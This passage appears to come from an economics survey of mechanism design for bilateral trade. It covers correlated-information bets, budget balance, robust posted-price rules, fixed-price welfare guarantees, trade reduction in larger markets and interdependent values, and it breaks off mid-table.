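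## Using correlation between the parties' information

A house buyer who knows that the neighbourhood is improving will value the house more, and will also suspect that the seller knows this and wants a high price. Most of the mechanisms described so far rely on the assumption that types are independent, which rules out such links. Correlation undermines the expected-externality mechanism, but a designer can also use correlation to discourage lying. If a party's value affects what it expects the other to report, a bet on the other's report can make lying expensive.

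### A bet that is fair only to honest parties

Suppose that each party's valuation is either high or low, with equal probability, and that the two parties' types match with probability 0.8. The mechanism makes each party bet that the other will report the same type. A party wins K/3 if the reports match and loses 4K/3 if they differ. If the other party is honest, an honest party wins with probability 0.8 and breaks even on average, while a party that lies wins with probability 0.2 and loses K on average. The bet therefore deters any lie that would otherwise gain less than K.

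If the types match with probability q, a party must either win (1 − q)K/(2q − 1) or lose qK/(2q − 1) on the bet. The table shows how quickly these sums grow as the types approach independence. Its last column gives the largest gain from lying that a bet can deter if a party can lose at most 1.

| Probability of a match | Win | Loss | Largest K if the loss is at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.125K | 1.125K | 0.89 |
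| 0.8 | 0.33K | 1.33K | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 2K | 3K | 0.33 |
| 0.55 | 4.5K | 5.5K | 0.18 |
| 0.51 | 24.5K | 25.5K | 0.04 |

### When the bets exist

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean worked out the general condition, called convex independence, in papers from 1985 and 1988. Each type of a party assigns a probability to every combination of the other parties' types. Convex independence requires that no type's list of probabilities is a weighted average of the lists of that party's other types.

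Bets on the seller's report can fail when one buyer type's belief is an average of other types' beliefs. Suppose three types of buyer think the seller has a low cost with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A bet's expected value is linear in this probability, so a bet that is fair at 0.5 and loses money at 0.2 must make money at 0.8. No bet can therefore be fair to the middle type and deter both other types from imitating it. If the seller has three possible costs instead of two, the three types' beliefs usually form the corners of a triangle, and for each corner there is a bet that is fair there and loses money at the other two.

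Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021), in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*, show how to turn such bets into fees. Let v(t) be the rent that type t would keep under some existing mechanism, and let z(t) be a bet that is fair to type t and costs every other type something on average. A party that reports t pays

v(t) + α(t)z(t).

Type t expects to pay exactly its rent. Another type s would also face the bet if it imitated t, and will not want to do so if α(t) is larger than (v(s) − v(t)) divided by the expected cost of z(t) to type s. With finitely many types, some α(t) is large enough for every s. Crémer and McLean proved that a designer can take all the rents this way, whatever the rents are, if and only if convex independence holds.

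These fees can cover the deficit of Groves payments when the buyer and seller already know their types, which a single entry fee cannot do. The bets make it possible to charge each type its own expected gain, so the fees raise as much as entry charges agreed before the parties learn their types. The organiser can return the money left after covering the deficit in fixed sums, so the parties keep the full gains from trade without an outside subsidy on average.

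### A continuum of values

Reny and McAfee (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mecanism Design*, extended the theorem to types that vary continuously. Their condition, the counterpart of convex independence, is that no type's beliefs are a weighted average of other types' beliefs. A designer can then keep every type's rent below any chosen positive amount, but cannot always reduce it to exactly zero. A type very close to t has almost the same beliefs as t, so a bet that is fair to t costs the nearby type almost nothing, and there may be no α(t) large enough to deter it. Lopomo and colleagues give an example in which exact extraction fails even with an infinite menu of fees.

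Reny and McAfee also showed that a single buyer and a single seller can trade efficiently if their values are suitably correlated. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2013), in *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design*, set out the payments. When the parties trade, the seller receives the buyer's reported value, which makes honesty a dominant strategy for the seller. Let Q be the probability that a buyer of value r assigns to the seller's cost being at most r. Let D be the rate at which the probability of a cost below r falls as the buyer's true value rises past r. A buyer who reports r pays

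r − Q(1 − Q)/D if they trade, and Q²/D if they do not.

A buyer who understates its value expects higher costs than an honest buyer with the reported value would. It therefore expects to fail to trade, and to pay the second charge, more often than that honest buyer would. The mechanism requires that higher-value buyers always expect higher costs, and that these beliefs do not shift too abruptly as value rises. Formally, for each reported value, the buyer's true value minus the ratio of its probability of trading to the rate at which that probability falls must not decrease as the true value rises.

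Suppose that each party's value is the sum of a common component that nobody knows anything about in advance and a private component drawn uniformly between −1/2 and 1/2. The difference between the two values then has the same distribution as in the uniform example, so the gains from trade again average 1/6. A buyer with any value thinks the seller's cost is below its own value with probability 1/2, so Q = 1/2, and D = 1. The buyer pays its value minus 1/4 if there is trade and 1/4 if there is no trade.

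If a buyer who values the good at 7.3 meets a seller whose cost is 7.0, the buyer pays 7.05, the seller receives 7.3 and the organiser contributes 0.25. If the seller's cost is 7.5, they do not trade and the buyer pays the organiser 0.25. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the buyer and the organiser both break even on average, and the seller expects to receive the whole gain from trade, 1/6. A fixed fee can share this gain with the buyer. Unlike in the uniform example, efficient trade needs no subsidy on average.

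The method's weakness is that the payments grow without limit as the values approach independence, because D approaches zero. A larger market does not help. Satterthwaite and colleagues extend the mechanism to m buyers and m sellers and find that a buyer who fails to trade loses an amount that does not shrink as m grows, while the largest possible deficit grows in proportion to m. An ordinary double auction in the same market loses a share of the gains that falls with 1/m², and their calculations suggest that this loss may be negligible with as few as 8 or 16 traders on each side.

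### Who takes the other side of the bet

In these mechanisms, an organiser collects the losses and pays the winnings. Without an organiser, two traders have to take the opposite side of each other's bets, which gives each a reason to lie.

In the earlier case where types match with probability 0.8, a bet could have the buyer pay the seller 4K/3 when the reports differ and receive K/3 when they match. Both parties break even if both are honest, and a buyer who lies expects to lose K. But a seller who lies makes the reports differ more often and expects to gain K. Every balanced bet that is fair to all four types is a multiple of this one, positive or negative, so any such bet that penalizes one party for lying rewards the other for lying by the same amount.

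Correlation can still help two traders because it changes how much each expects to gain by lying. In Manea and Maskin's example, the buyer values the good at 4 or 1 and the seller at 3 or 1/2. With independent types, the rents exceeded the gains from trade by 1/8. Suppose instead that a buyer at 4 meets a seller at 3 with probability q, and a buyer at 1 meets a seller at 1/2 with the same probability. If q is 0.8, the parties can trade at 3 when the values are 4 and 3, at 1 when they are 1 and 1/2, and at 2 when they are 4 and 1/2. A buyer at 4 then expects to gain 1.2 by being honest. By claiming to be at 1, the buyer would pay only 1 but would trade only a fifth of the time, for an expected gain of 0.6.

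Prices of this kind work whenever q is at least 4/7. When q is lower, adding the two parties' honesty conditions shows that no balanced payments work, and bets between the traders cancel out of the sum. If high-value buyers tend to meet low-cost sellers (q below 1/2), the problem is worse than when values and costs are independent.

A third party who takes the other side of both bets removes this limit. Let q be 0.55. The prices stay the same, except that the price is 2.3 when the buyer's value is 4 and the seller's is 1/2. A buyer who reports 1 also bets that the seller will report 1/2, and a seller who reports 3 bets that the buyer will report 4. Each trader who bets gains 0.225 if right and loses 0.275 if wrong.

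| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Probability | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Third party keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.275 | 3 | 3.225 | −0.225 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0.225 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.275 | 0.775 | 1 | −0.225 |
| 1 | 3 (no trade) | 0.225 | 0.275 | −0.275 | 0.55 |

Without the bet, a buyer with a value of 4 would gain 1.35 by claiming a value of 1, but only 1.315 by telling the truth. The bet reduces the gain from lying to 1.30. It also reduces what a low-cost seller would gain by lying from 1.125 to 1.075, compared with 1.085 for telling the truth. The third party breaks even on average, as long as neither trader colludes with it or with the other trader.

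### Balancing the budget within a group

Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, show when a group can balance its budget without an outsider. They keep Crémer and McLean's condition, which ensures that a lie by one party shows up in the pattern of reports, and add a condition called identifiability, which ensures that an innocent party can collect the penalty. Identifiability requires that, whenever the reports depart from the honest pattern, at least one party makes a report that could not result from that party alone lying, given how the others' reports vary with it. The mechanism can pay that party for the report without rewarding a lie.

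If both conditions hold, a group can carry out any decision rule that has a non-negative expected surplus, while keeping payments always balanced and participation voluntary at the interim stage. It can also divide the expected surplus among the parties and their types in any way. Even a party that already knows its own type can propose an efficient mechanism and keep the whole surplus. If either condition fails, efficiency is impossible for some preferences but not all, as the traders with q above 4/7 show.

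A simpler scheme, in which a member of the group who is not party to a bet takes the other side of it, can fail. Kosenok and Severinov explain that this member's own type is correlated with the bettors' types, so the member may expect to lose and refuse to take part. The scheme is safe if the member has no private information. Such a member has nothing to misreport, so identifiability holds automatically, which is why an uninformed third party is enough to help two traders.

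With only two traders, no distribution satisfies identifiability if they have equal numbers of types, and Kosenok and Severinov conjecture that the same is true with unequal numbers. With three or more parties, almost every distribution satisfies both conditions if nobody has more types than there are combinations of the others' types. The exception is three parties with two types each, where about 88% of randomly drawn distributions satisfy identifiability.

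In one example, two buyers and two sellers with independent types cannot trade efficiently. Shifting a little probability from the combination of types with the smallest gains from trade to the combination with the largest makes efficient trade possible. But the smaller the shift, the larger the payments have to be.

Without a mechanism of this kind, correlation does not always make efficient trade possible between two traders. Dobzinski and Shaulker (2024), in *Bilateral Trade with Correlated Values*, show that no deterministic Bayesian mechanism can guarantee more than about 74% of the highest possible value of the good for every joint distribution. If honesty must be a dominant strategy for both traders, no mechanism can guarantee any constant share of that value.

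### Risk, limited wealth and the right to veto

The theorems assume that parties care only about average amounts of money and can pay whatever they lose. These losses can be large even in small transactions. In the example with the third party, if q is 0.51, the loser of each bet has to pay about 2.7, although the gains from trade average only 1.24. One of the parties who could lose that much is a buyer who values the good at 1.

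A risk-averse party must be paid to accept a fair bet, and for small risks this payment is roughly proportional to the bet's variance. Deterring the same lie takes about 1,400 times as much variance when the parties' types match with probability 0.51 as when they match with probability 0.8. When correlation is weak, compensating the parties for risk can therefore cost more than efficient trade is worth. Limited liability also makes weak correlation harder to use. If types match with probability 0.51, a fair bet on which a party can lose at most 1 will not deter a lie that gains it more than 0.04.

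A right to veto the result limits the mechanism more strictly, because a party can refuse any loss. In the example, the mechanism cannot charge a buyer at 1 more than 1 for the good, or charge that buyer anything if no trade occurs. A buyer at 4 can therefore gain at least 3(1 − q) by imitating a buyer at 1, and a seller at 1/2 can gain at least 2.5(1 − q) by imitating a seller at 3. The gains from trade cover these rents only if q is at least 4/7. Below 4/7, a third party who breaks even on average no longer helps.

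Compte and Jehiel reached a much more general result in *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design* (2009). In their model, two parties can divide a known sum or take their outside options, and only each party knows the value of its own. There is no outside money, and either party can insist on its outside option whatever the mechanism decides. If the gain from agreement can be arbitrarily small whatever either party's outside option is, some inefficiency is unavoidable for virtually all distributions, however strong the correlation. This result does not apply to the example with q above 4/7, because the gains from trade there are always at least 1/2.

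### How common is the condition?

With a fixed, finite number of types, almost all distributions satisfy convex independence for a party if the others have at least as many combinations of types as that party has types. The distributions that violate it have zero volume. McAfee and Reny concluded that rents from private information were an artefact of assuming that types are independent. If so, much of mechanism design, including the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, would rest on a special case.

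Neeman objected in 2004 that full extraction requires a party's beliefs to determine its preferences. Two potential buyers of a house may hold the same beliefs about the market, and so about the seller, while one values the house more because of a larger family. Both would then value any bet on the seller's report equally. If the mechanism is to sell the house to either type of buyer, the one with the higher value can claim the lower value and keep the difference between the two.

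In *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, Heifetz and Neeman (2006) argued that models in which beliefs determine preferences are rare. A designer who is unsure which of two models describes the parties should be able to consider a mixture of the two, and beliefs determine preferences in the mixture only if they do so in both models. The models that permit full extraction therefore lie on an outer face of the set of all models, like the points on one side of a cube. They are also negligible in a sense that extends zero volume to infinitely many dimensions. The argument does not apply to Crémer and McLean's result because they hold the number of types fixed, and mixing two models generally increases it.

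Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, reached the opposite conclusion with a topological definition of "generic". A set of models is generic in this sense if it contains the intersection of countably many open sets, each of which comes arbitrarily close to every model. They start from a model with finitely many types that permits full extraction. They reduce every payment slightly, so that the mechanism still extracts nearly all the surplus in all sufficiently similar models, and exclude the few types that would refuse to take part.

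Heifetz and Neeman give an example of a mechanism that charges some bidders their full value of 2. If their value is really a little below 2, the mechanism loses all of them, though a slightly lower charge would have kept them.

The two results are compatible because a set can be topologically large and still have zero volume. Heifetz and Neeman note that, by a standard measure of distance, any given model has models arbitrarily close to it in which beliefs determine preferences and others in which they do not. Neither definition of size gives the probability that a real negotiation satisfies the condition.

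Chen and Xiong's method depends on excluding individuals, which is impossible for a public good that everyone can use. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*, avoid this restriction and show that the condition holds for topologically almost all ways beliefs can depend on types. Their result requires the other parties to have infinitely many possible types. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2015) prove in *The Genericity of the McAfee-Reny Condition for Full Surplus Extraction* that if a buyer's value varies continuously but the seller has only a few possible costs, the condition can fail, and small changes in the buyer's beliefs will not restore it.

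Despite their result, Gizatulina and Hellwig agree that full extraction is unlikely in practice. They think the main obstacle is that a designer seldom knows precisely how the parties' beliefs depend on their types. Robert Wilson objected more generally to mechanisms that rely on such knowledge.

### Learning the correlation from records

A designer might estimate the correlation from past transactions, but a weaker correlation requires more data. If types match with probability 0.79 and the designer believes it is 0.8, the bet costs an honest party K/60 on average. If the true probability is 0.50 and the designer believes it is 0.51, the same one-percentage-point error costs an honest party K/2. To keep the typical error in the bet's average payoff to K/60, the designer needs about 1,600 past transactions when the probability is 0.8 and about 2.25 million when it is 0.51.

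The designer can sometimes extract the full surplus without first identifying the distribution. In *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014), Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues studied an auctioneer who knows that the true distribution is one of a finite list and can draw samples from the true distribution. They let the bidders' payments depend on the samples as well as on the other bids. If each distribution on the list would permit full extraction on its own, a single auction extracts the full surplus under all of them, using fewer samples than there are distributions on the list.

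Sampling may not help an auctioneer exploit correlation when the list of possible distributions is infinite. In *Mechanism Design with Unknown Correlated Distributions*, Albert, Conitzer and Stone (2017) showed that if the list is a sequence of distributions approaching independence, no number of samples lets the auctioneer guarantee more revenue than it could earn if values were independent. But they found that an auction designed for one correlated distribution can extract nearly all the surplus under sufficiently similar ones, so approximate knowledge of the distribution can be enough when the correlation is strong.

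## Trading rules that do not rely on known beliefs

A designer needs a probability distribution to calculate an expected externality, a fair bet or an entry charge. In 1987 Robert Wilson objected that no designer has one. Economists attribute beliefs to traders to model how they choose under uncertainty, but nobody can look those beliefs up and write them into the rules of a market. Many economists now follow the Wilson doctrine, which holds that trading rules should depend only on things like bids and offers.

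As Satterthwaite and colleagues explain, Wilson also objected to the assumption that beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows what everyone else believes, knows that the others know it, and so on. The double auction meets his other objection but not this one. Its rules use only the bid and the ask, so an organiser who knows nothing about the traders can run it. But to arrive at the bid (2/3)b + 1/12 in the uniform example, a buyer has to know how sellers' costs are distributed and how sellers will set their asks.

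### The common-prior assumption

Most of the theory derives every party's beliefs from a single prior. John Harsanyi introduced this approach in the late 1960s, in his work on games with private information. The parties in his models start with the same probabilities and form different beliefs only because they learn different things. Robert Aumann defended the assumption by arguing that two people with exactly the same information have no reason to assign different probabilities. In 1976 he proved that if two people share a prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

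Yet people openly disagree about companies' prospects and election outcomes, and they bet on them. Stephen Morris's *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995) examined the main defences of the assumption and found none convincing in general. Rationality requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another, but it does not determine the person's initial beliefs. A long shared record can bring people to agree, but only about things that happen often. Some theorists also fear that a model with freely chosen priors could explain anything, which is a reason to choose priors carefully but not evidence that real people share one.

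The dispute matters little for one buyer and one seller with independent types, because their beliefs always fit a single prior. The harder assumption to justify is that each party knows the other's beliefs and the designer knows the beliefs of both.

### Rules that work whatever the parties believe

In *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris asked which rules work for all the beliefs that parties might hold about each other's valuations, about each other's beliefs, and so on. As Čopič and Ponsatí (2016) point out in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, such a rule for two parties with private values must make honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that honesty is each party's best choice whatever the other reports. If a buyer would gain from a false report when the seller reported 0.4, then a buyer with the same value who was certain that the seller would report 0.4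 would lie, and the rule would not work for all beliefs.

This result concerns rules that fix the outcome for each pair of valuations. When a randomly chosen party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the outcome also depends on that party's beliefs.

If the budget must balance exactly and either party may refuse the result ex post, the only dominant-strategy rules are posted prices and lotteries over posted prices. A posted price is fixed before the parties report anything, and they trade if both accept it. Hagerty and Rogerson showed in 1987 that only these rules qualify under some technical conditions, and Čopič and Ponsatí proved the result without those conditions.

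The reason is easiest to see for rules without lotteries. Since either party can refuse a loss and the budget balances, no money changes hands unless they trade. The price the buyer pays can depend only on the seller's report, because otherwise the buyer would choose the report that gave the lowest price. Likewise, the price the seller receives can depend only on the buyer's report. These two prices are equal because the budget balances. So if one party's report changes and the two still trade, the price stays the same. A series of such changes connects any two pairs of valuations at which trade occurs, so every trade takes place at the same price.

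Some rules that don't look like lotteries over posted prices are equivalent to them. In an example from Čopič and Ponsatí, the buyer reports b, the seller reports s, and they trade at the midpoint with probability b − s when b exceeds s. A posted price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 falls between s and b with the same probability, and when it does, it equals the midpoint on average. Each pair of types therefore has the same expected gains under both rules.

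In the uniform example, a posted price p yields average gains of p(1 − p)/2. The best price is 1/2, which yields 1/8, or 75% of the first best, compared with 84% for the best Bayesian rule. At this price, a buyer who values the good at 0.6 and a seller who values it at 0.4 trade, though they would not in the double auction, while a buyer at 0.9 and a seller at 0.6 trade only in the double auction.

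The designer still needs some idea of the distribution to choose a good price. A mistake reduces the gains, but it gives nobody a reason to lie or stay out. Suppose again that the designer believes sellers' costs are uniform between 0 and 1 when they are really uniform between 0 and 1/2. A price of 1/2 then captures 86% of the first-best gains. With the same mistaken belief, the AGV mechanism captures about 96.4%, provided that the parties committed in advance and sellers stay honest. A mechanism that gives some parties a reason to lie can therefore be more efficient than one that never does.

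### What a fixed price guarantees

Computer scientists often judge trading rules by welfare, which is the value of the good to whoever ends up with it. Welfare includes what the good was already worth to the seller, while the gains from trade count only the increase over that value. In the uniform example, efficient trade raises the good's average value from 1/2 to 2/3, and trade at a price of 1/2 raises it to 5/8. That price therefore achieves 94% of first-best welfare, but only 75% of the first-best gains.

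When the buyer's and seller's valuations are independent, the best fixed price always achieves at least 73.8% of first-best welfare, and no higher share holds for all distributions. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact share, 0.738024, in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*. Earlier that year, Giambartolomei and de Keijzer (2026) had placed it between 0.7292 and 0.73805 in *On the Approximation Ratio of Optimal Fixed-Price Mechanisms*. Jiang, Gao and Cai independently found the same number as Lin and colleagues, who checked their main theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

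The worst cases combine ordinary buyers with a very rare one who values the good far more. Suppose the seller's cost is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the buyer's value is 1,000 with probability 1 in 1,000 and 0.99 otherwise. At a price of 0.5, the low-cost seller trades with every buyer, but the high-cost seller refuses. At a price of 2, both types of seller trade with the rare buyer, but ordinary buyers refuse. Each price achieves about 75% of first-best welfare, and no price does noticeably better. Lin and colleagues approach the exact limit by spreading the costs and the ordinary buyers' values over a range.

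A fixed price does not guarantee any constant share of the gains from trade. Lin and colleagues calculate how the share it does guarantee depends on the size of the possible gains relative to the good's average value to the seller.

| First-best gains, relative to the good's value to the seller | Share of those gains that the best fixed price guarantees |
|---|---|
| 2.6 times as large | 64% |
| Equal | 54% |
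| One tenth | 36% |
| One hundredth | 26% |

The best fixed price can lose most of the gains from trade only if worthwhile trades are rare, and the share it guarantees falls toward zero slowly as they become rarer. *Fixed Price Approximability of the Optimal Gain From Trade* (2017) shows that the first-best gains exceed those from the best fixed price by a factor that grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of 1/r, where r is the probability that trade is worthwhile.

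Weaker conditions on honesty allow better guarantees. In *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026) let the buyer make an offer at or above a preset minimum. Honesty is then a dominant strategy only for the seller, and the guaranteed share of welfare rises to 74.6%. If honesty only has to be best on average for both parties, the best rule guarantees about 88.8%, according to Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*. That rule also guarantees half of the first-best gains, so requiring robustness to beliefs reduces the guaranteed share of gains far more than the guaranteed share of welfare.

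### Prices based on one past valuation

A designer who doesn't know the distribution of traders' valuations may still have a record of one earlier trader's valuation. If buyers' and sellers' valuations come from the same distribution, setting the price equal to that recorded valuation achieves exactly half of the first-best gains from trade on average, whatever the distribution is.

To prove this, let D be the average distance between two independent draws. The buyer's value is the higher one half the time, so the first-best gains average D/2. The price, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are three independent draws. The distance between the lowest and highest of three numbers is half the sum of the three distances between pairs, so it averages 3D/2. The parties trade only when the seller's cost is lowest and the buyer's value is highest, which is one of six equally likely orders, so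 the average gains are D/4, half the first-best gains.

If the buyer's and seller's valuations come from the same distribution, setting the price equal to one past valuation from the seller's side secures three quarters of first-best welfare. *Improved Approximation Ratios of Fixed-Price Mechanisms in Bilateral Trades* (Liu, Ren and Wang, 2023) shows that no other way of choosing a price from that one valuation, even at random, has a better guarantee. A designer who knows the distribution can guarantee (2 + √2)/4, or about 85%, according to *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade* (Kang, Pernice and Vondrák, 2021). Giambartolomei and de Keijzer report that a single past valuation from the seller's side still secures half of first-best welfare if the two distributions may differ.

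Paying a broker reduces these shares. In Hajiaghayi, Peng and Shin's *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2026), the broker takes two past valuations, offers the buyer the higher one as a price and the seller the lower one, and keeps the difference if they trade. If everyone's valuations come from the same distribution, this guarantees 7/24 of the first-best gains and two thirds of first-best welfare. In the uniform example, total gains are 1/20, of which the broker keeps a third, compared with 1/12 when a single past valuation sets the price.

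### Burning money

The buyer's price can also exceed the seller's if the organiser destroys or keeps the difference, which is called burning money. When types are independent, this never helps the traders under Bayesian rules, or under dominant-strategy rules that don't use lotteries. But Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, constructed a rule that leaves a surplus and yields larger expected gains than any posted price. Babaioff and colleagues show that such rules can leave the traders far better off than any posted price, even without counting the burnt money.

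The argument starts with two pairs that no single price can serve, such as a seller at 0.1 with a buyer at 0.45, and a seller at 0.55 with a buyer at 0.9. Under any lottery over posted prices, the two pairs' probabilities of trading add up to at most one. A dominant-strategy rule without lotteries cannot serve both pairs, because it would then also have to let the seller at 0.1 trade with the buyer at 0.9. That buyer would pay at most 0.45 and that seller would receive at least 0.55, which leaves a deficit.

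Suppose instead that each of the original pairs trades with probability 8/9, and that the seller at 0.1 and the buyer at 0.9 always trade. The buyer at 0.9 could have had an 8/9 chance of trading at a price of 0.45, and pays 0.9 for the remaining 1/9, so the total payment is 8/9 × 0.45 + 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.5. The seller at 0.1 receives 8/9 × 0.55 + 1/9 × 0.1 = 0.5, so there is no longer a deficit. But to keep traders with every other possible valuation honest, the rule must discard the whole gain from the original pairs' trades. For example, when the buyer at 0.45 trades with the seller at 0.1, the buyer pays 0.45, the seller receives 0.1, and neither gets the difference.

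The traders benefit when the designer links many such pairs in a chain. In Babaioff and colleagues' construction, a seller and a buyer two links apart trade more than half the time and keep more than half of the possible gain, while at most three of these combinations can trade at any single price. If nearly all the gains come from such combinations, the traders can be better off than under the best posted price by an arbitrarily large factor. Babaioff and colleagues chose the distributions to produce this result, and under other distributions no rule of this kind achieves more than a tiny share of the first-best gains. Burning money therefore does not guarantee a constant share of the first-best gains in settings where posted prices cannot.

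### Many traders

With several buyers and sellers, the offers of people who do not trade can set the price for those who do, so the designer does not need to know how traders' values are distributed. Preston McAfee published a rule of this kind, called trade reduction, in 1992. It ranks bids from highest to lowest and asks from lowest to highest, pairs them in order, and finds the last pair, k, in which the bid is at least as high as the ask. The trial price is the midpoint of the next bid and ask. If it lies between pair k's ask and bid, all k pairs trade at that price. Otherwise pair k does not trade, the remaining buyers pay that pair's bid, and the remaining sellers receive its ask.

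Suppose four buyers bid 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four sellers ask 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Three trades are worthwhile, with total gains of 1.4. The trial price is 0.65, which is too high for the buyer who bid 0.6, so the third pair does not trade. The other two buyers pay 0.6 each, and the other two sellers receive 0.5 each. The missed trade forgoes gains of 0.1, and the organiser keeps 0.2. If the fourth seller had asked 0.7, the trial price would have been 0.55, all three pairs would have traded, and the organiser would have kept nothing.

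Honesty is a dominant strategy because traders can't improve their price without losing the trade. The buyer who values the good at 0.6 could get it by bidding more than 0.65, but would then pay 0.65. A single buyer and seller gain nothing from the rule, because they are always the pair that drops out.

The dropped trade is the least valuable of the k, so the market loses at most 1/k of the gains. The loss is much smaller in large markets. With m buyers and m sellers whose valuations are uniform, the gap between the last pair's valuations is on the order of 1/m and total gains grow in proportion to m, so the share lost falls in proportion to 1/m². The organiser keeps this gap on about m/2 trades, so its income stays roughly constant as the market grows, and the share of the gains that traders lose falls only in proportion to 1/m. Babaioff and colleagues note that Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and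 Aumann have extended the rule to balance the budget exactly.

A posted price does less well in a large market. In the uniform case, a price of 1/2 balances supply and demand on average, but it can't adjust when more buyers than sellers accept it. The share of the gains lost as a result falls only at the rate 1/√m.

An ordinary double auction does adjust. In the version Satterthwaite and colleagues analyse, the price is the (m + 1)th lowest of all 2m bids and asks, which is 0.6 in the example with four traders on each side. Sellers can never raise the price at which they sell, so asking their true value is a dominant strategy. The buyer whose value is 0.6 sets the price, and could lower it to 0.55 by bidding 0.55. In a larger market, a buyer's bid is less likely to set the price, and a low bid is more likely to lose the trade to someone with a similar value. Buyers therefore understate their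 values by an amount that falls at a rate of 1/m.

This understatement prevents only a few trades, each worth about 1/m, so the share of gains lost falls at the rate 1/m². In 2002, Satterthwaite and Williams proved that, with independent types, no Bayesian incentive-compatible, voluntary and unsubsidised rule approaches efficiency faster in all markets. Buyers still need beliefs to decide how far to understate their values. But as the market grows, the best understatement approaches zero whatever the distribution, so a buyer who bids their true value loses little.

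## When one party's information affects the other's value

The seller of a used car often knows things about it that would change what the buyer is willing to pay. Economists call values interdependent when one party's value for the good depends on what another party knows.

Suppose giving up a car costs the seller c, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The car is worth 1.5c to the buyer, but only the seller knows c. Trade is always worthwhile and would yield an average gain of 1/4. But every seller will accept only if the price is at least 1, and the average car is worth only 0.75 to the buyer. At any lower price p, only sellers with costs up to p accept, and their cars are worth 0.75p to the buyer on average. The buyer therefore refuses every price. This is a version of the market for "lemons", or bad cars, that George Akerlof described in 1970.

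No other voluntary, unsubsidised mechanism does better. Let q(c) be the probability that a seller with cost c trades. The seller's average information rent is at least the integral of c·q(c), while the average gains from trade are the integral of 0.5c·q(c), half that minimum. The gains can therefore cover the rents only if there is no trade. With independent private values, the best such mechanism always achieves at least a fixed share of the first-best gains, but here it achieves none. If the car were worth at least 2c to the buyer, a price of 1 would make every sale possible.

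In the lemons problem, the only obstacle to efficient trade is getting both parties to participate. Trade is always efficient, so the mechanism can prescribe it whatever the value of c. If the parties sign a contract before the seller learns c, any price between 0.5 and 0.75 gives both an expected gain. An outsider could also make every sale possible by contributing 0.25. But when the efficient decision depends on private information, interdependence can make it impossible to induce honest reporting, even with subsidies and compulsory participation.

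### Why Groves and AGV payments stop working

In *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Mezzetti (2003) adapts an example from Maskin and Dasgupta in which two companies want to drill for oil on the same land. Only company A knows the quantity of oil, θ, which lies between 0 and 2. The land is worth 2θ to A and 4θ − 2 to B, so A should get it if θ is below 1 and B if θ is above 1.

Groves payments would pay A an amount equal to B's value from the decision. Since only A knows θ, the mechanism has to calculate B's value from A's report. A would always report 2, let B have the land and collect 6. With private values, A's report could affect A's payment only through the decision, but here it also changes the value that the mechanism calculates for B. AGV payments have the same flaw because they are averages of such values.

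Other payments based on A's report also fail. A must receive the same payment for all reports that lead to the same decision, or it would choose the best-paid one. Let T be the extra amount that A receives for giving up the land. If θ is 1.5, A gives up the land only if T is at least 3. But if θ is 0.5, A should take the land, which is then worth only 1 to it, and it would rather have T.

The problem arises because A's information affects B's value more than A's own. The single-crossing condition rules this out by requiring each party's information to affect its own value more than anyone else's. Eric Maskin and Partha Dasgupta showed in 1992 and 2000 that an auction can be efficient under this condition if each bidder's information is one-dimensional, meaning it can be described by a single number, called a signal. The winner pays what the good would have been worth to it if its signal had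 been just high enough to win.

Suppose that two bidders have signals of 0.8 and 0.4, and that each values the good at its own signal plus half of the other's. Their values are 1.0 and 0.8, so the first bidder wins. It would have won with any signal above 0.4. At a signal of 0.4, the good would have been worth 0.6 to it, so it pays 0.6. The second bidder could win only by reporting a signal above 0.8, and would then pay 1.2 for a good worth 0.8 to it.

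Honesty is each bidder's best choice if the other is honest, whatever the two signals are, but it isn't a dominant strategy. If the second bidder had a signal of 0.9 but reported 0.4, a first bidder with a signal of 0.3 would value the good at 0.75 and could get it for 0.6 by exaggerating. According to *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, mechanisms of this kind have many equilibria, and many of them are inefficient. For example, if signals lie between 0 and 1, there is an inefficient equilibrium in which one bidder always reports 1 and the other always reports 0.

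### The effect on trade and partnerships

Even when single crossing makes honest reporting possible, voluntary trade may still require an outside subsidy. In a variant of the uniform example, the seller's signal s and the buyer's signal b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The seller values the good at s + γb and the buyer values it at b + γs, where γ is between 0 and 1. Trade is still efficient when b exceeds s, but the gain is only (1 − γ)(b − s).

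Interdependence does not change the information rents needed to keep the parties honest, because a party's own signal still changes its value one for one. Under efficient trade, these rents total 1/3 on average. The gains from trade average (1 − γ)/6, so they shrink as the interdependence γ grows. The necessary subsidy is the difference, (1 + γ)/6.

If two equal partners have values of this form, their rents average 1/12 in total, as with private values, while the gains from dissolving the partnership average (1 − γ)/6. Equal ownership therefore allows efficient dissolution only if γ is at most 1/2.

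| γ | First-best gains | Subsidy for efficient trade | Second best, as a share of first-best gains | Left over when equal partners separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 84% | 0.083 |
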